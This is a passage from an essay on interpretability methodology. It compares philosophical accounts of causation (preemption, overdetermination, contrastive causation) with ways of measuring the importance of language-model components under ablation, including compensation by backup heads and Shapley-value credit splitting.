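The argument is sound, but Mueller's claim that a simple ablation finds the primary cause and misses the backup in cases of preemption holds only if the backup is incomplete. With a perfect backup, the effect depends on neither, as Lewis had already noted, and single ablations miss both. Mueller also acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination among components of a large language model. The effects of components usually add up, so ablating any one of them has some effect. Overdetermination is easier to find in text, where a chain of thought can state the same result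 several times.

### Contribution or dispensability?

One view is that a part's real contribution is the effect it has when compensation is blocked. Hall's argument that "cause" covers two relations supports this view. The relations are production, in which one event helps bring about another, and dependence, in which the second event would not have happened without the first. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering doesn't depend on it.

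An event can also depend on something that did not help produce it. In another of Hall's examples, Billy shoots down an enemy plane that would have shot down Suzy's bomber. The bombing depends on Billy, although he is hundreds of miles away and plays no part in producing it. Direct effect roughly corresponds to production, and total effect to dependence. In the IOI circuit, the heads that keep the name movers from attending to "John" have a role something like Billy's.

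The case for production is that Suzy's throw is no less a cause because Billy is standing next to her. By the same reasoning, a head that does the same work in two models should get the same credit in both, even if only one model has a backup for it.

However, blocking compensation creates a system that never occurs naturally, in which the primary is gone but the backup behaves as if it were still there. Halpern discusses a similar problem with a train. An engineer flips a switch, so the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin further on. If we imagine that she had not flipped the switch, but hold fixed that the train isn't on the left-hand track, then the train is on neither track and never arrives. The flip therefore counts as a cause of its arrival.

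Halpern excludes such results by disregarding imagined situations that are less normal than the actual one. For networks, this rule may exclude too much. A backup that stays inactive after its primary is removed is also abnormal, so the rule could exclude the comparison that made P a cause. In the train example, whether the flip counts as a cause also depends on the choice of variables. If one variable records which track the train takes, the flip is not a cause. Dividing a network into heads instead of layers could likewise change which parts count as causes.

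Blocking compensation also gives odd results for erasure. In another case that Halpern discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The man survives. If we hold the poison fixed, he would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival, even though it only countered a danger it had created. For the same reason, a component whose output always triggers its own cancellation would get full credit. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the problem is general, and that the strategy counterfactual theories use for preemption and overdetermination gives wrong results for switches and for a case of double prevention, which is the structure of Billy's dogfight.

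The opposing view is that total effect is the right measure of a part's importance, because a part the model can replace is dispensable. McGrath and colleagues write that measuring importance by the damage an ablation does "seems like a reasonable definition". Compensation is part of how the model works, and total effect can be measured without switching it off.

But a model that can do without either of two parts may still need one of them. If one is a perfect backup for the other, removing either alone changes nothing, so total effect identifies neither as a cause of the correct answer. McGrath and colleagues concede that total effect does not fully reflect the structure of the intact network, and add that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. The measure may therefore be least reliable for the parts that matter most. It also relies on artificial situations,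 since models never undergo these ablations in ordinary use.

### Choosing the quantity by the question

A third view is that the right measure depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Question | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|
| What produced this particular answer? | The part's effect with compensation blocked |
| Which parts can a developer prune? | The total effect of removing all of them together |
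| What will an edit do? | The total effect of that exact edit, with compensation allowed |
| What could take over if a part failed? | The effect of each other part once that part is gone |

Mueller makes a similar distinction. Pruning or editing a model may require only the components that affect its output, but predicting how it will behave on new inputs also requires some components that affect only intermediate steps. Mueller's example is how Pythia-70M, a small model, continues numbered lists. The published circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but didn't show where it came from. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output and found earlier features that detect numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

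Some philosophers likewise hold that every causal claim involves a contrast. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake instead of leaving empty-handed caused her illness, but stealing it instead of buying it did not. In an ablation, the contrast is with the value that replaces the original one.

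Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, gives an example in which what counts as a cause depends on which alternatives are allowed. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, then under Halpern's definition Julie alone is the cause. If her only alternative was half a dose, Jane is also part of the cause, although neither woman did anything different. Dyrkolbotn finds this unreasonable and prefers to count any contribution as a cause. By analogy, whether one component of a network counts as a cause could depend on whether another is replaced with zero or with a weaker value.

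Choosing a measure by its purpose is convincing for pruning and editing, where the researcher can make the change and see what happens. Even there, ablating the original part may be a poor guide. Mueller cites evidence that the places where interventions had the largest effects were not the best places to edit a model. The approach is less convincing for explanation, because the purpose doesn't always determine the measure. "Why did the model answer 28?" can mean either where the number came from or what the answer depended on. A researcher could also choose whichever measure supports a preferred conclusion. Researchers who want to explain an answer should therefore report the effect both with and without compensation.

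### Splitting the credit

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acted in the intact network or to the parts that compensate after an ablation. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, divide the credit between them. If the parts are added to an empty system one at a time, each changes the score by some amount when it joins. A part's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. The values add up to the score of the whole system minus that of the empty one.

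In the earlier example, a later component offsets 70% of the loss of an early one, either by replacement or by erasure. The first three numeric columns show the effect on the logit.

| | Early part alone | Later part alone | Both | Credit to early part | Credit to later part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Erasure | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | −0.35 |

Under replacement, the early part changes the logit by 1 if it joins first and by 0.3 if it joins second. The average is 0.65, halfway between its direct effect and its total effect. We can tell replacement from erasure by the sign of the later part's credit, but not by the early part's credit alone.

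Shapley values do not distinguish preemption from overdetermination, because they depend only on the score of each combination of parts, not on which part produced the result. Billy gets half the credit for breaking a bottle that his rock never touched. Each additional backup also reduces the primary part's share. If one head produces the entire effect and has eight perfect backups, each of the nine heads gets one ninth of the credit.

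The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so researchers usually have to estimate the values from a sample. Most combinations also lack many parts, which takes the model further from normal operation than freezing one backup does. For sentences in a chain of thought, researchers must still decide whether to let the model regenerate a missing sentence.
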